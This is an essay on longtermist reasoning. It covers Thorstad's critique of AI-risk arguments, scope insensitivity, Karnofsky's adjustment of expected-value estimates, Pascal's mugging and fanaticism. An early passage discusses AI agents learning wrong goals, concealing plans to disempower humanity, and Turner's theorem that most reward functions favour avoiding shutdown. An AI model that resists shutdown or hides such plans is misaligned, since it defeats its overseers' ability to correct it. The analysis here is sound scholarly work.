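The usual informal evidence for AI risk is that AI systems learn the wrong goals. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can give the right answer, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do. Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to reveal its plan.

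He then turns to a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of the best plan starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. To compare choices, they shuffle the rewards among the states and count how often each choice is best. Suppose a very patient agent can stay forever in any one of three states or be shut down, and all four rewards differ. Shutdown is best in only a quarter of the shufflings, so the agent does better by avoiding it on "most" reward functions.

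Thorstad has three objections. First, resisting shutdown explains how an AI already bent on taking over might succeed, but not why it would want to. Second, the result is easy to reverse. If the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave, the same count implies that most agents will choose to go there. Either that would work, and the danger has a simple fix, or the agents would recognize the trick, and counting states is a poor guide to what they will do. Third, the number of shufflings that favor some behavior isn't the probability of that behavior. Thorstad isn't likely to harm an old lady crossing the street just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

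The last objection seems right, and it also applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about possible minds. The key question is which goals training tends to produce, and it can't be resolved with a theorem that doesn't model training.

Thorstad argues that if the main arguments for AI takeover are weak, reducing existential risk looks less urgent, and poverty, global health and climate change look better by comparison, because many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of the century. The size of this effect depends on how low the risk falls. Carlsmith originally gave his premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent. Reducing both of the premises that Thorstad attacks to 10 percent gives 0.2 percent, which is still twice the 0.1 percent that Greaves and MacAskill assumed. With their lowest estimate of future lives and their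 guess about what money can achieve, the risk would have to fall to about one in four million before malaria nets did more good than work on AI risk. Gaps in the arguments for AI takeover don't make it that improbable. Thorstad's criticism matters more to a donor who would put AI first only if the risk were near Ord's one in ten.

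## Scope insensitivity and "shut up and multiply"

Few people feel that losing 10²⁴ future lives would be ten billion times as bad as losing 10¹⁴. Supporters of the astronomical-stakes argument reply that feelings are a poor guide to large numbers. They cite psychological research on scope insensitivity, in which people's concern or willingness to pay barely grows with the number of victims or goods at stake.

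### The bird survey

The best-known evidence came out of the legal dispute over the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Exxon expected the government to claim damages based on contingent valuation, a method that asks people what they would pay to protect something, even if they will never see it. Exxon paid a team of economists to examine the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) questioned shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta. The shoppers read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil and that wire nets over the ponds would save them. They wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, for the nets. The number of birds varied between groups.

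| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's 8.5 million, as described | Mean payment | Median payment | Answers analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | $88 | $25 | 281 |

If payments had risen in proportion to the number of birds, they would have gone from $80 to $8,000. Household budgets explain why nobody expected that, but not why someone willing to spend $80 would add almost nothing for a hundred times as many birds. Individual answers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so the survey could easily have missed a true rise of $20, but not one of several hundred dollars. William Desvousges wrote in 2010 that he had expected the survey to pass this simple test.

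### Why the number drops out

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, explain the result as "judgment by prototype". A shopper who reads about the ponds pictures one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and the feeling this image produces determines how much the shopper would pay. The image is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000. Kahneman and his co-authors find the same pattern in other tasks. For instance, people who look back on a painful medical procedure judge it by a typical moment and largely ignore how long it lasted.

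The number does have some effect when something draws attention to it, for example when the same person sees several versions. But people then tend to add where logic requires them to multiply. In one experiment, Kahneman and Ritov varied both the species and the percentage by which its population had fallen. A steeper fall added about the same amount to people's concern for a popular species as for an unpopular one. In another study they cite, people ranked conservation programs by adding a species' merits to its chance of survival, although calculating expected value requires multiplying the two.

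In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people also respond to proportions. Participants rated a plan to supply clean water and save 4,500 lives as more worthwhile in a refugee camp of 11,000 people than in one of 250,000. When asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant, others gave a median answer of 9,000 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 if it killed 290,000. Slovic calls this effect "psychophysical numbing". These results suggest another reading of the bird survey, in which the shoppers noticed that even the largest group was only about 2 percent of the birds.

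In *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* (2004), Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich tested whether emotion causes scope neglect. They asked students what they would give to save either one panda or four. Students offered much more for four than for one when dots represented the pandas, but the number made almost no difference when they saw appealing photographs. Hsee and Rottenstreich concluded that people judge value either by calculation, which depends on how much is at stake, or by feeling, which depends on whether anything is at stake.

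### How insensitive people are

Richard Carson, an economist who designs such surveys, argued that scope insensitivity comes mostly from small samples, vague descriptions, and settings such as shopping malls where people answer in a hurry. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups were willing to pay more for more of a good. In 19 of them, much of the value came from people who would never use the good themselves.

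He also reanalyzed the bird data. With the most extreme answers removed, his fitted line rises from about $48 for the smallest number of birds to about $64 for the largest. Two psychologists had repeated the survey with 87 people who thought aloud as they answered, and Carson found that their payments rose with the number of birds. By his equation, the typical payment doubles when the number of birds grows a hundredfold. (He still concedes that the original survey should probably count as evidence of insensitivity, for anyone willing to rely on quick interviews in a mall.)

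Carson's evidence refutes the claim that people always ignore quantity, but most of the responses he defends are small. In a survey about wilderness in the Rocky Mountains, people offered $28.54 to protect one area with about a tenth of the land and $78.90 to protect all 57 areas. Carson and a colleague also found that people would pay four times as much to reduce the risk from chlorinated drinking water when that risk was 600 times as high.

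Some of his examples may not measure how people respond to number. In one, a larger program to repair damage off Los Angeles helped two obscure species of fish along with bald eagles and peregrine falcons, while a smaller program helped only the fish. As Kahneman and colleagues point out, people may have paid more because they care more about eagles than about fish like the white croaker.

Carson's best point is that economic theory implies only that people should pay more for more of what they want, not how much more. Sometimes they have good reason to value a further increase less. Californians surveyed about raising the water level of Mono Lake placed a high value on the first two rises but a much lower value on a third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers. How much more people should pay was still unsettled two decades later. *On the adequacy of scope test results*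 (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) discusses a proposed standard for an "adequate" response. Its proposers had found that nearly all earlier surveys lacked the data needed to apply it.

The answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Desvousges and colleagues asked people about preventing oil spills, 34 percent of those asked whether they would pay $1,000 a year said yes, but only 3 percent of those asked to name their own figure gave $1,000 or more. If the dollar figures mostly express an attitude, as Kahneman thinks, they are weak evidence that anyone believes 200,000 birds matter no more than 2,000.

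Later research on donations has had mixed results. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave $2.38 on average after reading about one hungry girl and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions. A 2016 meta-analysis found that describing an identifiable victim has only a very small effect on giving, and a 2023 replication of the 2007 study, with about a thousand participants, found no effect. There is stronger evidence that people neglect numbers. Maximilian Maier, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2023) ran four studies in which 2,045 people said what they would give to help one person and then what they would give to help a group. Asking about one person first raised donations, but larger groups still did not get more than smaller ones. In a fifth study, which used a contingent valuation design, payments did grow with the number. The neglect therefore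 depends on the setting, and nobody has found a fixed rate at which human concern responds to quantity.

### Yudkowsky's rule

Yudkowsky popularized the bird survey in his 2007 post *Scope Insensitivity*. He concluded that people who want to do as much good as possible have to reason about the size of a number, because they will not feel the difference that extra zeros make.

A few months later he posed a harder case in "Torture vs. Dust Specks". Suppose either one person must be tortured for fifty years, or 3^^^3 people must each get a speck of dust in the eye, which they barely notice and forget at once. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. Yudkowsky said the answer was obvious and asked readers for theirs. He later said that he would choose the torture, and that people chose the specks mainly because of scope insensitivity.

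Most people would rather have one person tortured for fifty years than a googol people (10¹⁰⁰) tortured for one second less. They would also rather have those googol people suffer than a googol times as many suffer slightly less. Repeating this step eventually reduces the harm to a speck of dust in the eye of each of a vast number of people. Yudkowsky argues in "Circular Altruism" (2008) that someone who accepts every step but still prefers the specks to the torture has circular preferences.

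The same post applies multiplication to probability. One option saves 400 lives for certain, and another has a 90 percent chance of saving 500 and otherwise saves nobody. Many people choose the first, but if 500 people are in danger, the second looks better when the choice is described as letting 100 people die for certain or taking a 90 percent chance that nobody dies. The second option saves 450 lives on average, 50 more than the first, and Yudkowsky thinks people who turn it down are sacrificing those 50 lives for a feeling of certainty. He advised anyone more interested in helping than in feeling good to "shut up and multiply".

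Yudkowsky doesn't think arithmetic can replace moral intuition entirely. In a post a few days later, "The Intuitions Behind Utilitarianism", he says that someone who deleted every intuition would be left with the morality of a rock. In his view, multiplication should correct one intuition with another, because the feeling about the single bird is sound and a second bird suffers just as much as the first.

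### What the surveys leave undecided

That second intuition is a good reason to reject the pattern in the bird survey. Hardly anyone who saw all three versions side by side would defend paying the same for each. But rejecting it leaves open how value should grow with numbers. A comment on *scope insensitivity* objects that the studies don't establish how sensitive people ought to be, or whether naive multiplication would bring them closer to that level. The commenter adds that the number of birds rescued may not be what matters, since 50 birds might soon breed until they filled their habitat.

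Another difficulty is that people could resolve the inconsistency by caring less about small numbers instead of more about large ones. The shoppers offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, or four cents a bird, and at that rate 200,000 birds would be worth $8,000. But they offered only $88 for 200,000 birds, and applying that rate of 0.044 cents a bird to 2,000 birds gives 88 cents. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, called the second procedure "shut up and divide" in a 2010 post. If people feel little about the suffering of billions, perhaps consistency requires them to care less about the one child in front of them. In *Questioning the Foundations of EA*, he says he hasn't seen anyone effectively refute the argument. A plausible reply is that people judge best when they can picture what is at stake, as they can with one child, but the surveys don't test which feelings people should trust.

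Someone can agree with Yudkowsky that the dust specks are worse than the torture and still reject the idea that value grows in proportion to numbers. Suppose the badness of the specks grew only with the logarithm of their number, so that each tenfold increase added the same amount. 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, and its logarithm is roughly the same tower with one level removed, so the specks could still be worse than the torture. On the same scale, 10²⁴ future lives would count for only about 2.4 times as much as the eight billion people alive now, and 10⁵⁸ for less than six times as much, so the astronomical-stakes argument would fail.

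The case for proportional value has to come from ethics. Strata of the World (2020), a blog that explains expected value for beginners, treats it as beyond reasonable dispute that the thousandth life is worth as much as the first. The strongest reason for agreeing is that the alternatives make the value of a rescue depend on irrelevant facts. If value grew with the logarithm of the total number of people who ever live, saving a drowning child would be worth less if ancient Egypt turned out to have had more people than historians thought. Parfit raised a similar objection to a different theory, saying that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. This is a good argument for the fourth step in the case for AI risk work, that value adds up, and it doesn't depend on how much the shoppers in Atlanta offered.

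None of this supports the third step, the claim that lives count even if they would otherwise never exist. The birds in the survey would exist whether or not anyone saved them from the ponds. Someone with a person-affecting view can multiply correctly and still get zero, because they assign no value to creating a life.

### When the estimate is mostly noise

Multiplying also requires estimates, and Holden Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that rough ones mislead even when they are as likely to be too low as too high. A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, because most restaurants are not that good and three reviews are little evidence. Karnofsky thinks donors should likewise combine a rough estimate of a charity's impact with a prior,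 which is what they had reason to expect before seeing the estimate.

If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the best combined estimate is an average weighted by precision:

adjusted estimate = (m ÷ s² + X ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, X is the new estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that an action is worth 10. The adjusted value is 5 if e is 1, but only 10 ÷ 101, or about 0.1, if e is 10, as large as the estimate itself.

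When the error always grows with the estimate X, the formula becomes X ÷ (X² + 1), so above 1, a larger estimate gives a smaller result. Karnofsky used this to answer Pascal's mugging, the thought experiment about a stranger who promises an absurdly large reward. He also had in mind people who told him that charities working against extinction must be best on "any imaginable probability of success". If X is large enough, the formula requires cutting such an estimate by far more than 99.99 percent, even though a 99.99 percent cut may look cautious.

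A real example came a few weeks after Karnofsky's post, when GiveWell found errors in a published estimate that deworming cost $3.40 for each year of healthy life gained. The corrected cost was almost a hundred times higher. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* mentions the "major problems" it had found in the estimate's source, one of the most prominent in the field. In 2010 William MacAskill, then writing as Will Crouch, had used the $3.40 figure to defend a deworming charity, calculating that the cost would rise only to $4.60 even if the charity wasted 26 percent of its money. If a published estimate for a pill that millions of children had already taken could be wrong by a factor of almost a hundred, estimates of how much $100 reduces the risk from AI could be much further off.

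Choosing the highest of many estimates makes the problem worse. If ten charities are equally good and someone estimates each with the same amount of random error, the highest estimate will be too high by about one and a half standard deviations on average. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) notes that Karnofsky's post deals with the same problem without naming it. A donor who chooses AI risk because it has the highest estimate among many causes should expect that estimate to be inflated.

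In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. He thought Karnofsky was really criticizing careless calculation, since we should still maximize a correctly adjusted expected value. But he denied that a normal distribution, or even a log-normal one, was right for extreme cases such as Pascal's mugging.

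The shape of the prior makes an enormous difference. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 saves 0.025 lives when spent on malaria nets and between 100 and a trillion when spent on AI safety work. For a rough comparison, suppose that a $100 donation typically saves about 0.0025 lives. A normal prior can then have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0025 lives, with the error in each estimate as large as the estimate itself. A log-normal prior, which is a bell curve in powers of ten, can have a median of 0.0025 lives and a standard deviation of one power of ten, with an error in each estimate of three powers of ten.

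| Original estimate for $100 | Adjusted, normal prior | Adjusted, log-normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lives | 0.00000006 lives | 0.08 lives |
| 1 trillion lives | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ lives | 0.8 lives |

With the normal prior, AI work is practically worthless, and its value falls further as the assumed future gets bigger, because under a normal distribution an action 40,000 standard deviations better than average is all but impossible, whatever the evidence. A normal distribution is hard to defend as a description of the world, where a few actions, such as eradicating smallpox, have done vastly more good than most. With the log-normal prior, AI work is worth about three times as much as the nets on the lower estimate, and a future ten billion times larger makes the donation only ten times more valuable. But if the prior is half as wide in powers of ten, the 100 lives shrink to 0.006, and the nets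 do four times as much good as AI work. A commenter named David Barry showed that the results for ordinary charities also depended mainly on how widely donors thought charities differed.

Karnofsky didn't want people to settle such questions by formula. He thought the brain absorbs far more information about what actions usually achieve than anyone can write down, and that a stated intuition is often better than a calculation that omits most of that information. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* extends this to probabilities that have already been adjusted. It argues that if two such probabilities are equal, people should be more hesitant about the one with weaker reasoning behind it.

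Another commenter, Jonah S., replied that the best charities may be better than the rest by many powers of ten, and that unaided intuition often misses differences of that size. This is the most serious problem for Karnofsky's position, because he wants to use as a prior the same intuition that led people to say they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, sided with him. He wrote that effective people have a good "horse sense" for large and small effects and rarely multiply anything out. He added that the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroids and nuclear war, and that he never expected to have to choose in practice between a charity for existential risk and one for poverty. Ten years later he co-founded Anthropic, an AI company that says its purpose is to make the arrival of advanced AI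 safe.

Karnofsky also changed his priorities but kept his method. In 2011 he had said that he would give a conclusion more weight if several unrelated lines of reasoning supported it. When he made AI risk a priority in 2016, he cited at least a 10 percent chance that AI would transform the world within twenty years, and the small number of funders preparing for it.

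## Tiny probabilities of vast goods and the charge of fanaticism

Karnofsky's adjustment corrects estimates that are probably too high, but the charge of fanaticism would apply even if every estimate were right. Bostrom's most cautious figure for the supercluster, which assumes no digital minds, was 10²³ people at a time. Over a billion years that makes 10³⁰ lives, so lowering existential risk by one chance in 10²⁴ is worth a million lives on average. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, compares such a reduction with saving 100,000 people directly. Expected value favors the reduction, even though choosing it would almost certainly achieve nothing and leave 100,000 people to die.

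Fanaticism is the general principle behind that choice. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it roughly as the claim that, for any guaranteed value v and any probability ε above zero, there is some finite value V large enough that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v.

Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to accept this. The gamble is worth ε × V, so it beats the certain good whenever

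V > v ÷ ε

If v is a million lives and ε is one in 10⁵⁰, any prize above 10⁵⁶ lives is enough. For a total utilitarian such a prize is always conceivable, because each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before. Wilkinson notes that most rival theories of value have the same problem when combined with expected value. Even someone who judges a world by its average welfare could face it, since a blissful life could in principle last for any length of time.

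In practice, the cosmic endowment limits how much good can be at stake. If at most 10⁵⁸ lives could be gained, a chance of less than one in 10⁵⁸ of gaining them is worth less than saving one life for certain. But this limit comes from physics, and someone who gives a small probability to the physics being wrong has to consider larger gains.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. This number is far larger than the 3^^^3 in his dust-speck example. One can reach it by starting with 3, building a power tower of threes as tall as the last result, and repeating that step about 3^^^3 times.

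His worry came from Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It gives a hypothesis a starting probability of roughly

2^(−K)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Complicated stories therefore start out extremely improbable. But a very short program can compute 3^^^^3, so the mugger can raise the stakes enormously while making the story only slightly more complicated. Suppose the magic powers take a billion bits to describe. The starting probability is then about one in 10^300,000,000, and 3^^^^3 multiplied by that is still, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

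In his original wager, Pascal argued that we should believe in God because the reward might be infinite. The familiar reply is that for every imaginable god who rewards belief, there is another who rewards disbelief. With finite stakes, that reply works only if the possibilities cancel exactly. If paying the mugger makes the 3^^^^3 deaths even slightly less likely, the expected number of lives saved outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he couldn't say what was wrong with the calculation, and he worried about an AI that would simply act on it.

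Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with an offer. As the LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out, a firm policy of ignoring blackmail deals with Yudkowsky's mugger but not with Bostrom's. In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back many times over the next day. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger says he has magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

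10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Pascal had a better answer earlier in the conversation, when the mugger was still offering ordinary money. He said then that a promise of 20,000 livres was much less believable than a promise of 100. Once the mugger offers magic, Pascal gives every promise the same probability, however extravagant it is, so the mugger can name whatever number he needs. Pascal would be safe only if his confidence fell at least as fast as the offers rose.

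### Fifty thousand trades

People can arrive at fanaticism without calculating expected values. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 percent of the time. This looks like an excellent trade. The devil then keeps offering trades on the same terms, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

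| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Anyone who accepts all 50,000 trades will almost certainly die that night, yet no single trade looked like a mistake.

Beckstead and Thomas consider a chain of tickets that starts with a certain prize, where each later ticket offers a larger prize at a slightly lower probability. They show that every theory must be reckless, timid or intransitive, because enough small steps lead from certainty down to any probability above zero. A reckless theory, which Wilkinson calls fanatical, endorses the whole chain. A timid theory holds that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a minute drop in its probability. An intransitive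 theory ranks each ticket above the one before but does not rank the last above the first.

The philosopher Larry Temkin has explored the intransitive option at length. The usual objection is that people who preferred each ticket to the one before it, but the first to the last, would pay a little for each trade and then pay again to get the first ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think it reasonable to take the idea more seriously given the drawbacks of the alternatives.

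A reckless person must value some gambles more than anything those gambles can pay. The St. Petersburg game, for example, offers a one-half chance of 2 units of value, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every payout is finite. A reckless player would therefore give back any winnings to play again.

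Reckless people also become obsessed with infinite prizes, since if some finite prize justifies taking a chance, an infinite one does too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible but still spend almost everything they have looking for it, when they could have built a utopia. They think this obsession might change little about what we should do now, because keeping civilization alive and flourishing is probably the best route to either kind of prize. But it would change our reasons, so that, for example, the main reason not to smoke might be the chance of living until someone discovers how to give you infinite value.

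People who are undecided between moral theories may still have to choose recklessly. Suppose they weigh theories by probability, as they weigh outcomes, and give some small credence to one on which value has no upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas prove that, on fairly standard assumptions, such people must choose recklessly. They add that this could equally be a reason not to handle moral uncertainty that way.

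### Wilkinson's defense and Russell's reply

Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. The money could save one person from malaria for certain, or it could pay for research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that Dyson proposed as a computing medium for the extremely distant future. The donation has some minute chance of making the research succeed and leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice, however small that chance is.

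He admits that this is very counterintuitive but doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. He cites an experiment in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of being wrong as on evidence with a one in a million chance.

His most original argument relies on uncertainty about events that nobody can change. Suppose you reject fanaticism and think that a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number of people is no better than saving one person for certain. Suppose also that you have no idea how well life went in the Indus Valley during the Bronze Age, so the total value of all history could be almost anything. Saving one person hardly changes the chance that this total reaches any given target, because it makes a difference only if the total would otherwise be less than one life short. The gamble has about a one-in-a-million chance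 of making up a much larger shortfall. If your uncertainty is wide enough and the gamble could save enough people, it is more likely than the sure rescue to reach any given target. Nearly all decision theorists agree that an option with this property, called stochastic dominance, is better.

So you should choose the long shot. But you know in advance that if archaeologists discovered exactly how life in the Indus Valley had gone, your uncertainty would disappear and you would go back to thinking the long shot no better than saving one person, whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this inconsistency more absurd than fanaticism. The example requires uncertainty that nobody really has about the Indus Valley, with substantial chances of totals far beyond anything a Bronze Age population could have experienced. Uncertainty about how many distant planets have inhabitants may come closer.

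Wilkinson relies on the principle that if one option would not seem better than another whatever you learned, then it is not better now. Russell proves that fanatics violate this principle themselves. They have to accept games like the St. Petersburg game. If A is one such game, and B is a separate game with the same odds and slightly higher prizes, then B is clearly better. But once B is played, it pays some finite prize, and a fanatic would rather have an unplayed ticket to A. This is true of every prize B could pay, so Wilkinson's principle implies that B was not better than A even before it was played.

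Beckstead and Thomas have a related argument, that what we should do here can't depend on what happens in distant galaxies that we can't affect. Russell shows that this principle also fails if all that matters is the number of happy lives. Let W be a lottery that creates 2 happy lives with a chance of one half, 4 with a chance of one quarter, and so on. Let X and Y have the same odds as W but create one life fewer in each case, so that W is better than either. It should then be better to have W both here and in a distant galaxy than to have X here and Y there. But an extra coin toss can link the lotteries so that X or Y creates a single life while the other creates twice as many as W, minus one:

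X + Y = 1 + (2W − 1) = 2W

X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as W does in both places, so having W in both places can't be better.

Weaker versions of both principles, which avoid infinitely many possibilities, do support fanaticism given some further assumptions. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true and finds all the consistent views very strange. Greaves and MacAskill count fanaticism among the strongest objections to strong longtermism, and an EA Forum summary of Wilkinson's paper notes that they reply by citing his defense of fanaticism. Russell's proofs make that defense much less reassuring.

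### A ceiling on value

Fanaticism fails if there is a limit to how good things can get. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example that makes such a limit attractive. In its "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people at any one time live free and wonderfully happy lives, on an unspoiled Earth or elsewhere. Few people would trade a guarantee of that for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction. Refusing makes sense if the utopia is close to the limit, in which case many other futures might be close to the best possible too.

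The drawback of a ceiling on value is that our distance from it may depend on everything else that exists. If a great many galaxies were already full of flourishing aliens, ending poverty on Earth would add almost nothing to the value of the universe. Beckstead and Thomas find this very hard to believe.

They also show that a ceiling on value produces extreme caution. Suppose that 10 billion happy years bring you very close to the ceiling, and you are offered a coin toss that gives you those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone then offers to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ happy years if you accept one more second of misery on tails. You would have to refuse, because the extra years would add too little value to outweigh that second.

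A ceiling on value doesn't even rule out all long shots. In another of their cases, the historians of a utopia are almost certain that its past was wonderful too. If they are right, helping people now adds very little, because total value is already near the ceiling. One policy would help everyone alive, but only if the historians are right. Another would help just a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a horrible past is true. The second policy could be better. Avoiding fanaticism about harms also requires a limit on how bad things can get, so that beyond some point further suffering hardly matters.

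A ceiling on value also need not weaken the case for AI risk work much. Suppose value grows in proportion to the number of future lives until it reaches the ceiling. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk by one in a trillion, so it is worth a trillionth of the ceiling. That falls to 0.025 lives, their figure for malaria nets, only if the ceiling is as low as 25 billion lives, which is a quarter of the number of people alive at once in common-sense utopia.

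### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this idea more recently. Smith argues that people can't calculate with unlimited precision, so if they may ignore outcomes with no chance of happening, they must also be allowed to ignore outcomes with almost no chance. He prefers a cutoff that varies from one choice to another, which doesn't always rule out fanaticism. Monton argues that you only live once, and although maximizing expected value does well over a long enough run of gambles, nobody lives long enough to expect a win from gambles with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance.

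Wilkinson replies to Smith that the same tolerance would let people ignore probabilities slightly above the cutoff, then slightly above that, until they could ignore every probability. He replies to Monton that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so even very unlikely gambles will succeed somewhere. This reply works for charities that help different people, but humanity has only one future. However many donors try to save it, they will all succeed or fail together, with no other futures to balance a failure.

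A simple cutoff also fails when every outcome is improbable. In a fair lottery with ten million tickets, someone who ignores chances below one in a million would ignore every ticket's chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by applying it only to the very best and very worst outcomes, which together have less than the cutoff probability. But the repaired rule ranks 10⁸⁰ lives at a probability just below the cutoff no higher than one life at a probability just above it. It also still allows gambles that look nearly as reckless. With a cutoff of 0.00001, any certain good would be worth giving up for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize.

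### The leverage penalty and the doomsday argument

Two days after Yudkowsky's post appeared, Robin Hanson suggested in a comment that the fate of huge numbers of people is unlikely to depend on what any random person claims to be able to do. This idea became known as the leverage penalty. If one person can decide the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position. You should therefore start out giving yourself a chance of no more than about one in N of being that person. The expected number of lives at stake is then at most

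N × (1 ÷ N) = 1

Bostrom's Pascal needed a rule that a promise ten times as large is a tenth as believable. Under that rule, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

Yudkowsky objected in "Pascal's Muggle" (2013) that the penalty can make people ignore excellent evidence. If the mugger demonstrated his powers by doing something seemingly impossible in the sky, a person who had started at odds of one in 3^^^^3 would still have to disbelieve him, because no human brain could take in enough evidence to overcome those odds. With a smaller penalty, such as one in 10²⁴, about 80 independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each doubled the odds.

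Similar reasoning about humanity's place in history gives the doomsday argument, which Leslie defended. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that 200 billion people will ever live or that 10²⁴ will. About 100 billion have lived so far. If you regard yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives, your chance of having exactly your place in the order of births is one in 200 billion in the short history and one in 10²⁴ in the long one. Finding yourself this early is therefore 5 trillion times as likely if the history is short, and the probability of the long history falls from one half to about one in 5 trillion. Its contribution to the expected number of lives is

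10²⁴ ÷ (5 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10¹¹

This is only 200 billion lives, and starting with 10⁵⁸ gives the same answer. If the reasoning is sound, the size of the cosmic endowment has almost no effect on what we should do. AI risk work could still be worthwhile, since a trillionth of 200 billion lives for each $100 is 0.2 lives, about eight times the figure for malaria nets.

The doomsday argument depends on treating yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. Some philosophers add that your existence is evidence for a larger population, because a history with more people has more chances to include you. The two effects cancel exactly, which returns the probability of the long history to one half. But this addition implies that you can become nearly certain that the universe contains enormous numbers of people without making any astronomical observations. Philosophers still disagree about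 which assumption is right, so the doomsday argument is a reason to lower the expected size of the future by an unknown amount.

### Whether AI risk work is fanatical

Most published estimates of the risk from AI are not tiny. Ord put it at one in ten, and the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put it at 5 percent. It is prudent for a society to spend money to avoid a 5 percent chance of disaster. According to the EA Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging, people misuse the term for anything with high stakes, whatever the probability.

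But the value of an action depends on how much it changes the probability, the d in the formula d × V. One donor may change it very little, even if catastrophe is likely. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety and assumes that every dollar does equal good. For comparison, it includes Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin's estimate of the chance that an average American's vote would decide the 2008 presidential election.

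| Action | Chance of changing the outcome |
|---|---|
| $1 billion for AI safety | 1 in 100,000 |
| One vote | 1 in 60 million |
| $1 million for AI safety | 1 in 100 million |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion |
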